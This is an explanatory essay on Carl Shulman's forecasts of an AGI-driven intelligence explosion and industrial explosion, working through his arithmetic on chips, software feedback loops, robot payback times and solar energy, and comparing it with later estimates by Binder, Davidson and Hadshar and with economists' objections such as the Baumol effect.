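# Carl Shulman on the economic and military consequences of AGI

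## Shulman's method and how it entered AI forecasting

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who studies how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect economies and armies. AGI means AI that can do the work humans can do, including learning new occupations, at a competitive cost. Shulman studied philosophy at the University of Toronto and Harvard, then law at New York University. By 2023 he was advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk now called Coefficient Giving, and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He has written papers with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and keeps a blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, but he has made his views on AGI and the economy public mostly by speaking about them.

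Most of that talk took place in two long interviews. Dwarkesh Patel published the first on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, in two parts titled *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* and *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, published another six hours in June and July 2024, beginning with *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. No single text sets out Shulman's method and recommendations, so a reader has to piece them together from these conversations.

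Shulman expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the research that improves AI and each improvement helps produce the next. He expects an industrial explosion to follow, in which the improved AI runs robots and factories well enough that machines build more machines without human labour. Its speed depends on the doubling time, which is how long the computers, robots and power plants take to produce a second set of themselves. He thinks a few months is plausible. Forecasters in this debate call growth explosive from 30% a year, which doubles output in a little over two and a half years, so doubling in a few months would be far above the usual threshold. When Wiblin asked how likely it was that such a transition would at least clearly begin within 20 years, Shulman answered "more likely than not". He was less sure whether better software alone could drive the early phase or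 whether it would also take more and better chips.

The speed matters to Shulman because governments need time to prepare. They can watch and respond if AI goes from a small share of economic and scientific work to nearly all of it over 20 years, but mostly cannot if it takes two. His example is a system for tracking the locations of the world's advanced AI chips, which states would need before they could enforce limits on how companies use the chips. Setting one up would take years, because states would have to build political support, negotiate treaties and fix faults in enforcement. If AI software is doubling in capability every three months, or every month, by then, a government that waits for proof will start too late.

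A year earlier, Shulman had explained to Patel some of the arithmetic behind his timing. He assumed only that producing AGI takes more computation than a fruit fly's brain performs in a minute and less than evolution used to produce human brains. He spread his probability roughly evenly over the powers of ten between those limits, then asked how fast the field was moving through them. Using figures from Epoch, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, he estimated that training budgets were doubling about every six months, hardware efficiency about every two years and algorithmic efficiency in under a year. Together these make at least three and a half doublings a year, or more than elevenfold annual growth in "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better software. At roughly that rate, the industry would cross about half of the remaining range in about ten years, so about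 half of his probability had to lie in that part of the range.

The even spread is an assumption, and someone who thinks AGI needs nearly as much computation as evolution used will get a later date. Shulman also pointed out that training budgets cannot keep doubling every six months once a single run costs a noticeable share of world output. If the current scale-up doesn't produce AGI, he expects a long period of slower progress.

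### Arithmetic before opinion

Near the end of the second part of the 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel asked Shulman how he spends a working day, and his answer is the nearest thing to a statement of his method. He looks for factual data "early and often", preferably numbers, and does the simple arithmetic at once. When vague considerations point in opposite directions, he turns each into a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a few known quantities that aims only at the right order of magnitude. When someone mentions diminishing returns, for instance, he asks how many times output doubles for each doubling of input. He then checks whether the results fit into one consistent picture of the world.

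He also tries to be exhaustive. For his work on global catastrophes, he went through the scientific fields from anthropology to physics, then the industries that US statistical agencies recognise, then every list of threats he could find, and entered the candidates in a large spreadsheet. Most did not hold up when he examined them. For example, the press had wondered whether bee deaths might end humanity. Shulman found that the colony collapses were local, that beekeepers could breed replacements, and that even if every honeybee vanished, the plants they pollinate account for little of what people eat. Nuclear war, biological weapons and AI held up much better. He uses this result to answer the complaint that AI is just one more doomsday story among hundreds, since very few of those stories had an argument that survived scrutiny.

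Outsiders have to take some of this on trust. Shulman told Patel that he had a backlog of work not yet published, and that almost nobody else was examining these problems through his detailed models. He called his views contrarian and accepted that they conflict with the efficient market hypothesis, since investors who shared them would have valued AI companies at a large fraction of the world's assets.

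When arguing about AGI, Shulman insists on keeping the hypothetical fixed. Economists often doubt explosive growth because of the Baumol effect, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take a rising share of spending and so hold back the whole economy. They may say that even with unlimited research, firms would still need marketing, managers and entrepreneurs. Shulman replied to Wiblin that people already learn these jobs, so an AI that can learn any human occupation can learn them too. Economists who raise this objection have replaced AGI with something closer to the AI of the day. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he has watched several capable economists do this, and that some of them later revised their views considerably. His reply is logically fair, but it makes the whole argument conditional on someone building such an AI, and it gives no reason to think that anyone will,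 or when.

Shulman looks at living things to determine what machines could physically do. Cyanobacteria can double their numbers in 12 hours on sunlight, duckweed can do so in a couple of days, and a human brain runs on 20 watts. Each example proves that the feat is physically possible. To estimate how long engineers would need to match it, he uses payback times, which measure how long a machine must work to earn back its cost or, for energy equipment, to return the energy used to make it.

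### The input-output curve for chips

Computer chips best illustrate the method. Each improvement in chips has taken more research than the last. Shulman asks how much more, while some people conclude that progress must peter out. What he calls an input-output curve measures how many times research output doubles for each doubling of research effort. (It is unrelated to the input-output tables that record what industries buy from one another.) He made an early version about a decade before his interview with Patel, using data mainly from Intel and other chipmakers. In the interview, he used figures from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Over the period those figures cover, computing operations per second per dollar rose a millionfold, while the research workforce grew 18-fold.

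A millionfold gain in computing performance is about 20 doublings, and an 18-fold rise in researchers is about 4.2. That is about 4.8 doublings of performance for each doubling of researchers, which agrees with the "four to five" that Shulman quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast. As a cross-check, Patel recalled two yearly rates from the same paper, 35% growth in transistor density and 7% growth in researchers, which give a ratio of about 4.4 doublings of density per doubling of researchers.

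The ratio of 4.8 means that each doubling of performance took only about 16% more researchers than the one before. That is still a burden for an industry that hires humans, since it cannot keep multiplying its staff by 18. But if the researchers are programs running on the chips, doubling the computing power doubles the number of AI workers. The next doubling needs only about 16% more work, so most of the gain is left to speed up the research.

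Shulman's main caveat was that the argument holds only so far as AI can supply the inputs the research needs, because any other necessary input eventually becomes a bottleneck. He also thought the ratio had fallen somewhat by 2023, as chipmakers neared the end of Moore's law, the long run of regular doublings in what a chip can do.

### When the researchers are software

Shulman expects the intelligence explosion to start in software, because a better algorithm can run at once on every chip a company owns, while a better chip design helps only chips not yet made. In 2023 he assumed that software progress alone doubled effective compute every eight months. He estimated that each doubling takes 25 to 35% more effort than the last.

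If AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. If each doubling also needs 30% more work than the last, it takes 1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65 times as long. When the first doubling takes eight months, the next three take about 5.2, 3.4 and 2.2 months. Five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about 20 months, compared with 40 at a steady pace. Under this formula, any number of doublings would fit into less than 23 months, so something outside it has to stop the growth. Shulman's answer is that software eventually runs out of improvements to make on a given stock of hardware. In the interview, he used rounder figures of eight, four, two and one months.

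The result depends on the extra effort staying below 100%. At exactly 100%, twice the workers face twice the work and the pace stays the same. Above that, progress slows even as the workforce grows. The loop also needs a large productivity gain to start. Shulman remarked that a fax machine that makes office staff 0.1% more productive doesn't set off an explosion, and he told Patel to watch for the point at which AI raises the effective productivity of AI researchers by 50 or 100%. He thought this would come well before AI matched humans at everything, because cheap AI can do some useful tasks, such as writing practice problems for other AI systems, on a scale that no company would hire people for.

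The main objection is that AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use chips. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the stock of chips stays the same, each researcher has half as much computing power for experiments. Patel raised a version of this in 2023 when he asked about an idea that takes a $10 million training run to test. Shulman agreed that experiments on very large models would stay expensive, and said that researchers would look more to small networks and small problems whose lessons carry over to larger ones. He had already conceded that some of what forecasters count as software progress happened only because researchers had more computing power for experiments.

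If researchers and computing power count equally, doubling the researchers while the chips stay fixed multiplies research effort by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Each doubling then takes 1.3 ÷ 1.41 = 0.92 times as long as the last.

| What research depends on | Extra effort per doubling | Length of successive doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 25% | 8, 5.0, 3.1, 2.0 |
| Researchers only | 30% | 8, 5.2, 3.4, 2.2 |
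| Researchers only | 35% | 8, 5.4, 3.6, 2.5 |
| Researchers and a fixed stock of chips, equally | 30% | 8, 7.4, 6.8, 6.2 |
| Researchers only | 100% | 8, 8, 8, 8 |

The outcome depends far more on the weight given to computing power than on whether the extra effort is 25% or 35%, which Shulman was unsure about. With equal weights, the loop barely accelerates, and once chips carry more than about 62% of the weight, each doubling takes longer than the one before. More efficient software would ease the chip shortage somewhat, since researchers could train their test models on fewer chips. In 2024 Shulman named the strength of the software-only loop as one source of his uncertainty, and added that AI could also improve chip technology and help build more chip factories if software improvements alone were not enough.

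The most direct evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other labs.

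Twice the pace is the first step in Shulman's series, from eight months to four, and the part of the increase that METR credits to AI falls within the 50 to 100% range he said to watch for. The match is loose because he was talking about researchers' productivity, while METR measured the progress of models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. This counts against the strongest form of the objection, that extra AI labour adds nothing without extra chips. METR had no way to test what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, so that question remains open. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

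Forecasters have drawn different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reached a similar conclusion but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. Later in November, the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

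### Who took it up

Shulman influenced forecasting most clearly through Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020, and counted it as readily automatable only if firms could profitably reorganize their work around the AI within a year. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten), Davidson estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI following less than a year later.

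Davidson's model includes partial automation and bottlenecks that the simple loop leaves out. In the model, even infinite cognitive labour raises economic output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology are held constant. Some of Davidson's calculations closely resemble Shulman's, though. To show that computing power was already cheap enough, Davidson noted that an A100 chip rented for about $1 an hour and that a standard estimate of the brain's computation is ten times what the chip delivers, so a brain's worth of computing cost about $10 an hour.

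Shulman told Patel that Davidson's report "spun out of" his own earlier work, and that he had advised on it but Davidson had carried it forward. In the acknowledgements of the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text of the study, Davidson thanks Shulman first, "especially for introducing many of the core ideas". Davidson wrote in a forum post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, that the framework also builds on "Bio Anchors", an earlier report in which Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation AGI would need.

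There is less evidence of Shulman's influence on forecasters other than Davidson. The acknowledgements also list Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Leopold Aschenbrenner among those who gave feedback, along with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose review of economists' objections Shulman recommends. Kokotajlo wrote most of the forum post's account of the framework. He and Lifland later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research, and Aschenbrenner made a related forecast in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. These forecasters therefore knew Davidson's model, at least well enough to comment on it. Similarities between their forecasts and the model don't show that the forecasts derive from it, because the idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than any of this work. Shulman himself points back to Alan Turing, John von Neumann and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

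Both interviewers rate Shulman's influence very highly. Wiblin told listeners that probably nobody had done more than Shulman to shape how he imagines the future. Patel said that many of his earlier guests, whom he did not name, had traced their biggest ideas to Shulman. Because podcast hosts praise the people they are about to interview, this is weaker evidence than Davidson's acknowledgements.

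In 2023 Patel wrote that no part of his worldview was the same after the conversation. Yet Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, recalled that early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, and that he had spent a year and a half arguing that the models' weak grasp of basic learning made them less useful. His view changed over the three months to mid-November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and gave AI's advance in mathematics as a major reason. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

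In 2023 Patel objected to Shulman that a handful of exceptional people produce the breakthroughs in AI, so an AI that helps everyone else may hardly matter. Shulman accepted that some researchers are worth more than ten ordinary ones, but said that the stronger such bottlenecks are, the more of the gain arrives late, when AI can do the whole job. By 2026 Patel had come to think that AI research mostly rewards persistence on well-defined problems and a knack for connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, which were the things the mathematical AI systems had done best.

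## From automated thinking to factories that build factories

If AI takes over AI research, the first results are better programs on servers. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that many people stop following the argument there because they can't see how clever software would change industry or military power. He starts with what a human body adds to a brain. Wheels can replace legs in many workplaces, but robot hands are scarce. Manufacturers make them only in small, expensive runs, partly because nobody has had software good enough to control them. People have billions of hands but use them for little of the working day. Even in a modern factory, Shulman argued, workers often spend their time looking at things or deciding what to change.

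He therefore expects AI to begin by directing human workers. An untrained person could wear a headset linked to a smartphone, and an AI would watch through the camera and coach them through each movement. People who had lost their office jobs could also work this way. Shulman guessed that physical movement makes up about 10% of present work, so a rich country could increase its manual labour roughly tenfold before it had many robots.

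Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also arrived at a tenfold increase in physical output from this phase. They combined a doubling from better-coached workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office staff who move to manual work. The tripling looks too high. Damon Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts that tests the physical argument against US data, that a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces only about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs. He attributes about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could fix, such as poor management.

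### Converting the car industry

When Shulman spoke to Patel in 2023, the world's robot makers produced hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, the better ones at about $50,000 each. For far greater output, he looked to the car industry, which each year makes over 60 million vehicles and takes in more than $2 trillion. If a vehicle weighs about 1.5 tonnes, the industry's annual output is 90 million tonnes of machinery, enough for a billion robots of 90 kilograms. As a precedent, he cited the Second World War, when American manufacturers switched from civilian to military production over several years without any help from AI.

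The comparison by mass gives the number of robots the industry could make, a billion a year, if they became as cheap per kilogram as cars, so it's a poor guide to the first years after conversion. Two trillion dollars spread over a billion robots is $2,000 each. At the $50,000 Shulman quoted, the same money would buy 40 million. Shulman conceded that a kilogram of car is worth "somewhat less" than a kilogram of high-end robot, and expected savings on wages to help close the gap.

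Robot prices have at least started to fall. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reported in August that Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, after training on recordings of people operating machines remotely. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. Binder concludes that a lack of good control, rather than hardware, has held robots back, and that an AI able to do every remote job could provide that control.

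Robots that can fold laundry are still far from being able to build other robots, and humanoids are still rare. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total, and that the world's stock of robots of all kinds had taken six years to double. Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030, but only if demand rose very sharply.

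### Payback times and doubling times

Once robots can do the remaining manual work, the number of human workers no longer limits output. Growth then depends on how quickly the machines can double in number, which Shulman approaches by asking how quickly they earn back their price. He uses the example of Nvidia's H100 chip, which he thinks comes close to a human brain in operations per second, though with less memory. It cost about $30,000. If it did work for which a skilled person earns $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous work.

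Shulman estimated how quickly a robot could pay for itself, starting from a factory worker who earns $50,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock puts in about four times the hours, so it might produce $200,000 a year and repay a $50,000 price in three months. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour, and calculates that it would pay for itself in six weeks.

These are financial returns, and Shulman warned Patel that physical returns would diverge from them. A wage of $100 an hour reflects the scarcity of skilled people. When millions of chips can do the same job, the wage falls and each chip earns less for the same work. The price of a machine also covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner expects to use the factory for years.

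Shulman illustrated this to 80,000 Hours with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips. In 2022 it had revenue of about $70 billion and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To pay for all that plant and equipment in one year, it would have needed another $100 billion in sales, bringing its revenue to about $170 billion, or 2.4 times the actual figure. If the price of an H100 rose in the same proportion, the chip would still repay itself in about a month. This calculation leaves out the factories of TSMC's suppliers.

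Robots leave less room for higher costs. Owners commonly spread the cost of a factory over ten years, so doubling industry in a single year could raise capital costs up to tenfold. This increase follows from the accounting, but the savings Shulman expected to offset it are a forecast. With no wages to pay, far larger production runs and better designs, he thought a $50,000 robot might cost $5,000 at present rates of growth. The tenfold factory charge would bring it back to $50,000.

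Whether robots must get cheaper depends on how fast industry is forecast to double. If it doubles in T years, a factory built to last ten years must pay for itself in T years, which multiplies its cost by 10/T. If the robot's whole $50,000 price is treated as factory cost, it rises to $500,000/T, while the robot produces $200,000 × T before the doubling is complete. Cost and output are equal when T² = 2.5, which makes T about 1.6 years. Cutting the robot's price to a third lowers T to 11 months, and cutting it to a tenth lowers T to six months. Doubling in under two years therefore doesn't require cheaper robots, but doubling every few months does. The calculation values the robot's work at today's wages, which is a favorable assumption.

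Davidson and Hadshar reasoned in much the same way from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year. They estimated about two years, then halved it because AI would remove the labour cost of building robots. They also noted that US manufacturers own physical capital worth about twice the value they add each year, which again suggests two years. They expected better management to cut that to about one.

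### From eight months to one

Shulman cited studies that put the energy payback time at under a year for the leading solar cells and about eight months for thin-film panels in equatorial deserts. He extrapolated from these measurements to a one-month doubling time for energy. Solar panels cost about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s and about $1 by 2024, and he thought another tenfold improvement was well within physical limits. Cutting the eight-month payback time tenfold would bring it to about 24 days, which leaves little room within a month to produce the energy needed to build the panel factories.

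A solar panel can become much cheaper without taking much less energy to make. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder writes that the best iron and aluminium producers already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, and that decades of work have barely improved on this. Most of the energy savings would have to come from using less material.

Binder sketched a system built on that principle, with thin plastic solar sheets that last one year instead of 25, iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line. In about ten days, the system generates as much energy as was used to make it. When he includes the energy and time needed to build the factories, it could double every 16 days, or between ten days and a month depending on the design and transport delays. Physics therefore seems to allow Shulman's figure, but the design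 needs perovskite tandem solar cells, which nobody yet deploys at scale, and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. With today's solar panels, Binder's all-electric economy takes about 17 months to double.

Fast-growing energy wouldn't make the rest of industry grow as fast, either. Binder found that with existing production methods, free energy would shorten the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

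Shulman sets the limit to growth on Earth by the sunlight machines can collect and the heat the planet can shed. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Five per cent of that is 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly a million watts for each person alive. At 20 watts per brain, that would support 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI per person. Shulman valued their labour at "more than $50 billion" a year. At $100 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, it would be worth $43.8 billion, or about $55 billion without rounding the energy budget down to a million watts. These figures all assume today's wages, which would collapse if that much labour were available.

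The figure of 50,000 also depends on computers being as efficient as brains. Binder estimates that a current server uses 12 kilowatts to perform about 30 quadrillion operations a second. He assumes that one quadrillion operations a second is enough to match a brain, following a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith whose plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand. Each brain-equivalent would then need 400 watts, so the same energy budget would support 2,500 per person.

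Humanity uses about 18 trillion watts, so the ceiling is only about nine doublings away. This limits how far growth can accelerate through practice alone. Davidson and Hadshar found that across the whole economy, costs halve after about three doublings of production, and they assume that the growth rate doubles when costs halve. An industry that starts by doubling yearly would be doubling every six weeks when it reached the ceiling. It could reach a one-month doubling time much earlier only if AI researchers supplied the improvements in advance, as Shulman expects them to.

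### Slow organisms, slow factories and waiting

Wiblin objected that Shulman's examples from biology favour simple organisms. Bacteria double in hours and insects in weeks, but human populations grow by about 4% a year at best. An economy that makes computer chips looks more like the human case.

Shulman agreed that the trend is real and attributed it mostly to food and learning. Farmers who give chickens unlimited feed have bred birds that outgrow a wild adult in six weeks. Humans also spend many years learning, whereas an AI can copy everything another AI has learned. These factors explain why complex animals reproduce slowly, but they don't show that complex factories can reproduce quickly. As Binder notes, algae cannot generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Davidson and Hadshar use rats, whose population can double in about six weeks, as a cautious guide to how fast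 robots might eventually multiply. They treat this as a limit and estimate that the first robot doublings would take around a year.

Chip factories are a more practical problem, since they take years to build. Shulman replied that TSMC and its suppliers expand more slowly than they could because a factory without customers is ruinous, and because new engineers take time to train. He argued that AI would supply the engineers and that the returns would remove most of the risk. He also thought the companies were underestimating demand. By his account, TSMC said in 2023 that AI chips brought in 6% of its revenue and that it expected a share in the teens within five years, while he predicted a larger share.

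AI chips' share of TSMC's revenue had already reached the high teens in 2025, according to the earnings call reproduced by SemiWiki. *The Reordering To AI/HPC* (Bajarin, 2026) reports that TSMC then forecast growth through 2029 of 55 to 60% a year in AI chip revenue and about 25% a year in total revenue. Starting from 18%, those rates would take the share past 20% in 2026 and to about a third by 2028. In October 2026 the company's chairman said the AI forecast might be conservative, according to EconoTimes. Judged by the 2025 figure, Shulman's prediction hasn't strictly come true yet, but it very probably will.

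He was right about demand, but factories remain slow to build. TSMC's revenue reached $122.4 billion in 2025, as Manufacturing Dive reported, and the company expected about 44% more in 2026. At that rate revenue doubles in just under two years, though some of the growth may come from higher prices. Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会* (a report on TSMC's October earnings call), counted nearly 25 construction projects and up to $64 billion of investment in the year. Even so, a plant TSMC had just announced for Tainan, in southern Taiwan, won't start volume production until the first half of 2028.

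Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued over whether chip production would hold back everything else. One commenter expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, because extra money might not speed up such a complicated supply chain. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so firms could build more factories to compensate for long delays. But he admitted that he hadn't examined the industry in detail and that the broad categories in his data could hide a bottleneck. Another commenter suggested that production of older types of chip would be much easier to scale up than production of the most advanced ones.

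Some processes take time no matter how many workers there are. Shulman raised this problem himself, with examples such as growing a crystal or waiting for metal to cool, but said he had found no good candidate for a process that would stop fast growth. Binder has since found several that would slow it. Concrete has to set, furnace linings have to cure and new chip factories need time to reduce their defects. Silicon carbide crystals grow so slowly that Binder replaced them with ordinary silicon in his solar design, which made the equipment heavier.

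Construction delays slow growth more when growth is fast. Suppose capital would grow at a rate r if new factories worked at once, but they take a time τ to come into use. The growth rate g is then given by g = r × e^(−gτ). With a six-month delay, an economy that would have doubled every year takes about 16 months to double, and one that would have doubled every month takes three and a half. Ordinary construction times slow yearly doubling only modestly, but monthly doubling requires factories that can be built in weeks.

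### What US industry data imply

Binder's August article replaces the payback calculations with data on what factories actually use, taken from the US input-output tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. He assumed that robots and computers do all the work, that production methods stay as they were in 2017, and that firms reinvest everything they make. He then looked for the highest growth rate the economy could sustain, using a method John von Neumann devised.

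In symbols, x = Ax + Dx + gBx. Here x lists the output of each industry, Ax is the part that other industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The answer is the largest g for which every industry's output covers all three uses. Binder found that physical output would double about once a year, and in well under two years with construction delays. His earlier posts, which use 398 industries, show what each assumption costs when factories run around the clock with breaks for maintenance:

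| What *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes, step by step | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Nearly half of output consumed, not reinvested | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder writes in the article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. But in his earlier figures, such an increase lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. Growth would still be explosive by the usual threshold.

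The calculation supports the middle of Shulman's argument, that automated industry could double in about a year without new technology. It gives weaker support to doubling in a few months. In the third part of his series, Binder gets a doubling time of four to eight months by removing offices, building shorter-lived equipment and bringing back older production methods that used more labour and less machinery. He is confident about removing the offices, since robots don't need them, but much less confident about the equipment.

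These estimates are not independent of Shulman or of one another. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, the funder Shulman advised, and also held a position at the Future of Humanity Institute. Davidson commented on Binder's series. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of their two methods. But the underlying tables are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought the work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

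Binder and Shulman disagree most about how fast growth would start. Shulman told Patel that within a year of the first phase, robots could be doing more physical work than people, and that the number of robots could then double in months. Binder expects total production to take about four years to double the first time, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few of the machines that make machines, and because electricity supply is especially slow to expand. He estimates two years for the next doubling.

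The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* projects that the robot population would pass 20 million only around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth, even with factories running day and night. Its model covers only the United States and holds technology fixed, while Shulman was thinking of the world's car factories, directed by AI that keeps improving the designs. Even so, his estimate for the first year requires a much faster conversion than the wartime one he used as a precedent.

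## Growth, jobs and the economists' objections

Binder derived explosive growth by working through what 402 industries buy from one another. Standard growth theory gives the same result with far less detail if machines can do all human work. In the textbook model, output depends on labour, capital and technology. Savers can always pay for more capital, but the number of workers hardly changes, so each new machine adds less than the last and investment eventually stops being worthwhile. Shulman explained to 80,000 Hours that with AGI, investors can buy more labour as well.

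A common version of the model is Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour and K is capital. Doubling capital alone raises output by 23%. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output, so an economy that builds both can keep growing without new technology. How fast it grows depends on the share of output it saves and the cost of building an AI that does one person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put that cost at about $15,000. They calculated that growth would then exceed 30% a year if the economy saved about a fifth of its output, which is normal for a Western country.

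The result is sensitive to the cost of an AI worker, which assumes software as efficient as the brain and leaves out robots. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as they assumed, the cost rises to $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produces. Cheaper chips would lower the cost. In this model, halving it raises the growth rate by about 60%, and they assumed hardware prices were halving every two and a half years.

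Research adds a second loop, because AI workers also produce ideas that improve technology, and the extra output pays for more AI workers. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling of research effort eventually raises productivity across the US economy by only about 0.32 of a doubling, far below the 4.8 doublings in Shulman's chip example. Erdil and Besiroglu show that even at that rate, growth keeps accelerating if doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by more than about 60%. A similar loop may explain why growth sped up over most of history, as more output fed more people, who had more ideas. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children.

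One economist, Cunningham, follows the assumption to its conclusion in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft post from 2026. By his own account, he had worked on the economics of AI for two years before he seriously asked what would happen if computers could do everything people do. He imagines 100 million AI workers in the United States, doubling in number every year. With labour earning two thirds of income, he says, doubling the workforce would raise output by a third. The formula gives 59%, so he understates the increase. Once investment in capital catches up, output roughly doubles every year.

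He also answers the objection that firms take decades to adopt new technology. If firms close only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a fixed gap would take 20 years to halve. But if potential output doubles every year, the gap soon grows so large that closing 3.5% of it adds a lot to output, and annual growth passes 30% in the fourth year. The argument works only if firms close a constant fraction of the gap however wide it gets, and no past technology has tested that assumption.

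### What economists expect, and Shulman's diagnosis

Most economists expect far less growth than Shulman does. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and other groups to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people. The median economist then forecast US growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% when the survey set no conditions. AI experts forecast 5.3%. The economists gave this "rapid" scenario a 14% chance. Across the expert groups, disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from differing beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

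Economists most often gave slow adoption as the reason, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Cunningham finds the forecasts hard to understand, since the scenario describes 2030, which leaves AI another 20 years to improve. Some people had told him the medians were modest because AGI might also wreck the economy. He replied that economists who feared this would have lowered their pessimistic forecasts, but those forecasts seem to rise under rapid progress.

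Shulman thinks economists give such answers partly because they substitute present AI for AGI and partly out of professional habit. They have spent generations correcting people who feared that machines would cause mass unemployment, and have taught each new class of undergraduates that displaced workers find other jobs. Keynes expected working hours to fall much further than they did. Shulman thinks this history has left economists with an "allergic reaction" to the idea of a machine that can do every job. Wiblin, who trained as an economist, said he had often met the same reaction.

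The survey is weak evidence for this diagnosis. The economists' reasoning from electricity and personal computers fits it, but the scenario covered only "most" tasks, so they could have assumed that people would still be needed for the rest. Cunningham's admission about his own thinking is better evidence, though it concerns one person. The diagnosis doesn't fit Jones, the best-known critic. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, he starts by asking what happens if machines can perform every task a human can, and he calls faster growth "distinctly possible". He expects it to come slowly, and his reasons need a separate answer.

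### The Baumol effect in numbers

Those reasons are a form of the Baumol effect. In a simple model of it, output is Y = [aX^r + (1 − a)Z^r]^(1/r), where X is everything AI can expand without limit, Z is whatever stays fixed, and a is the share of spending that goes to X at the start. The exponent r is negative, and the further it is below zero, the harder it is to replace scarce goods with abundant ones. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r).

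If X and Z both start at 1, output also starts at 1. As X grows without limit, X^r approaches 0 and output approaches (1 − a)^(1/r). If 1% of the economy is fixed, output can rise at most 100-fold when r = −1, but only about threefold when r = −4.

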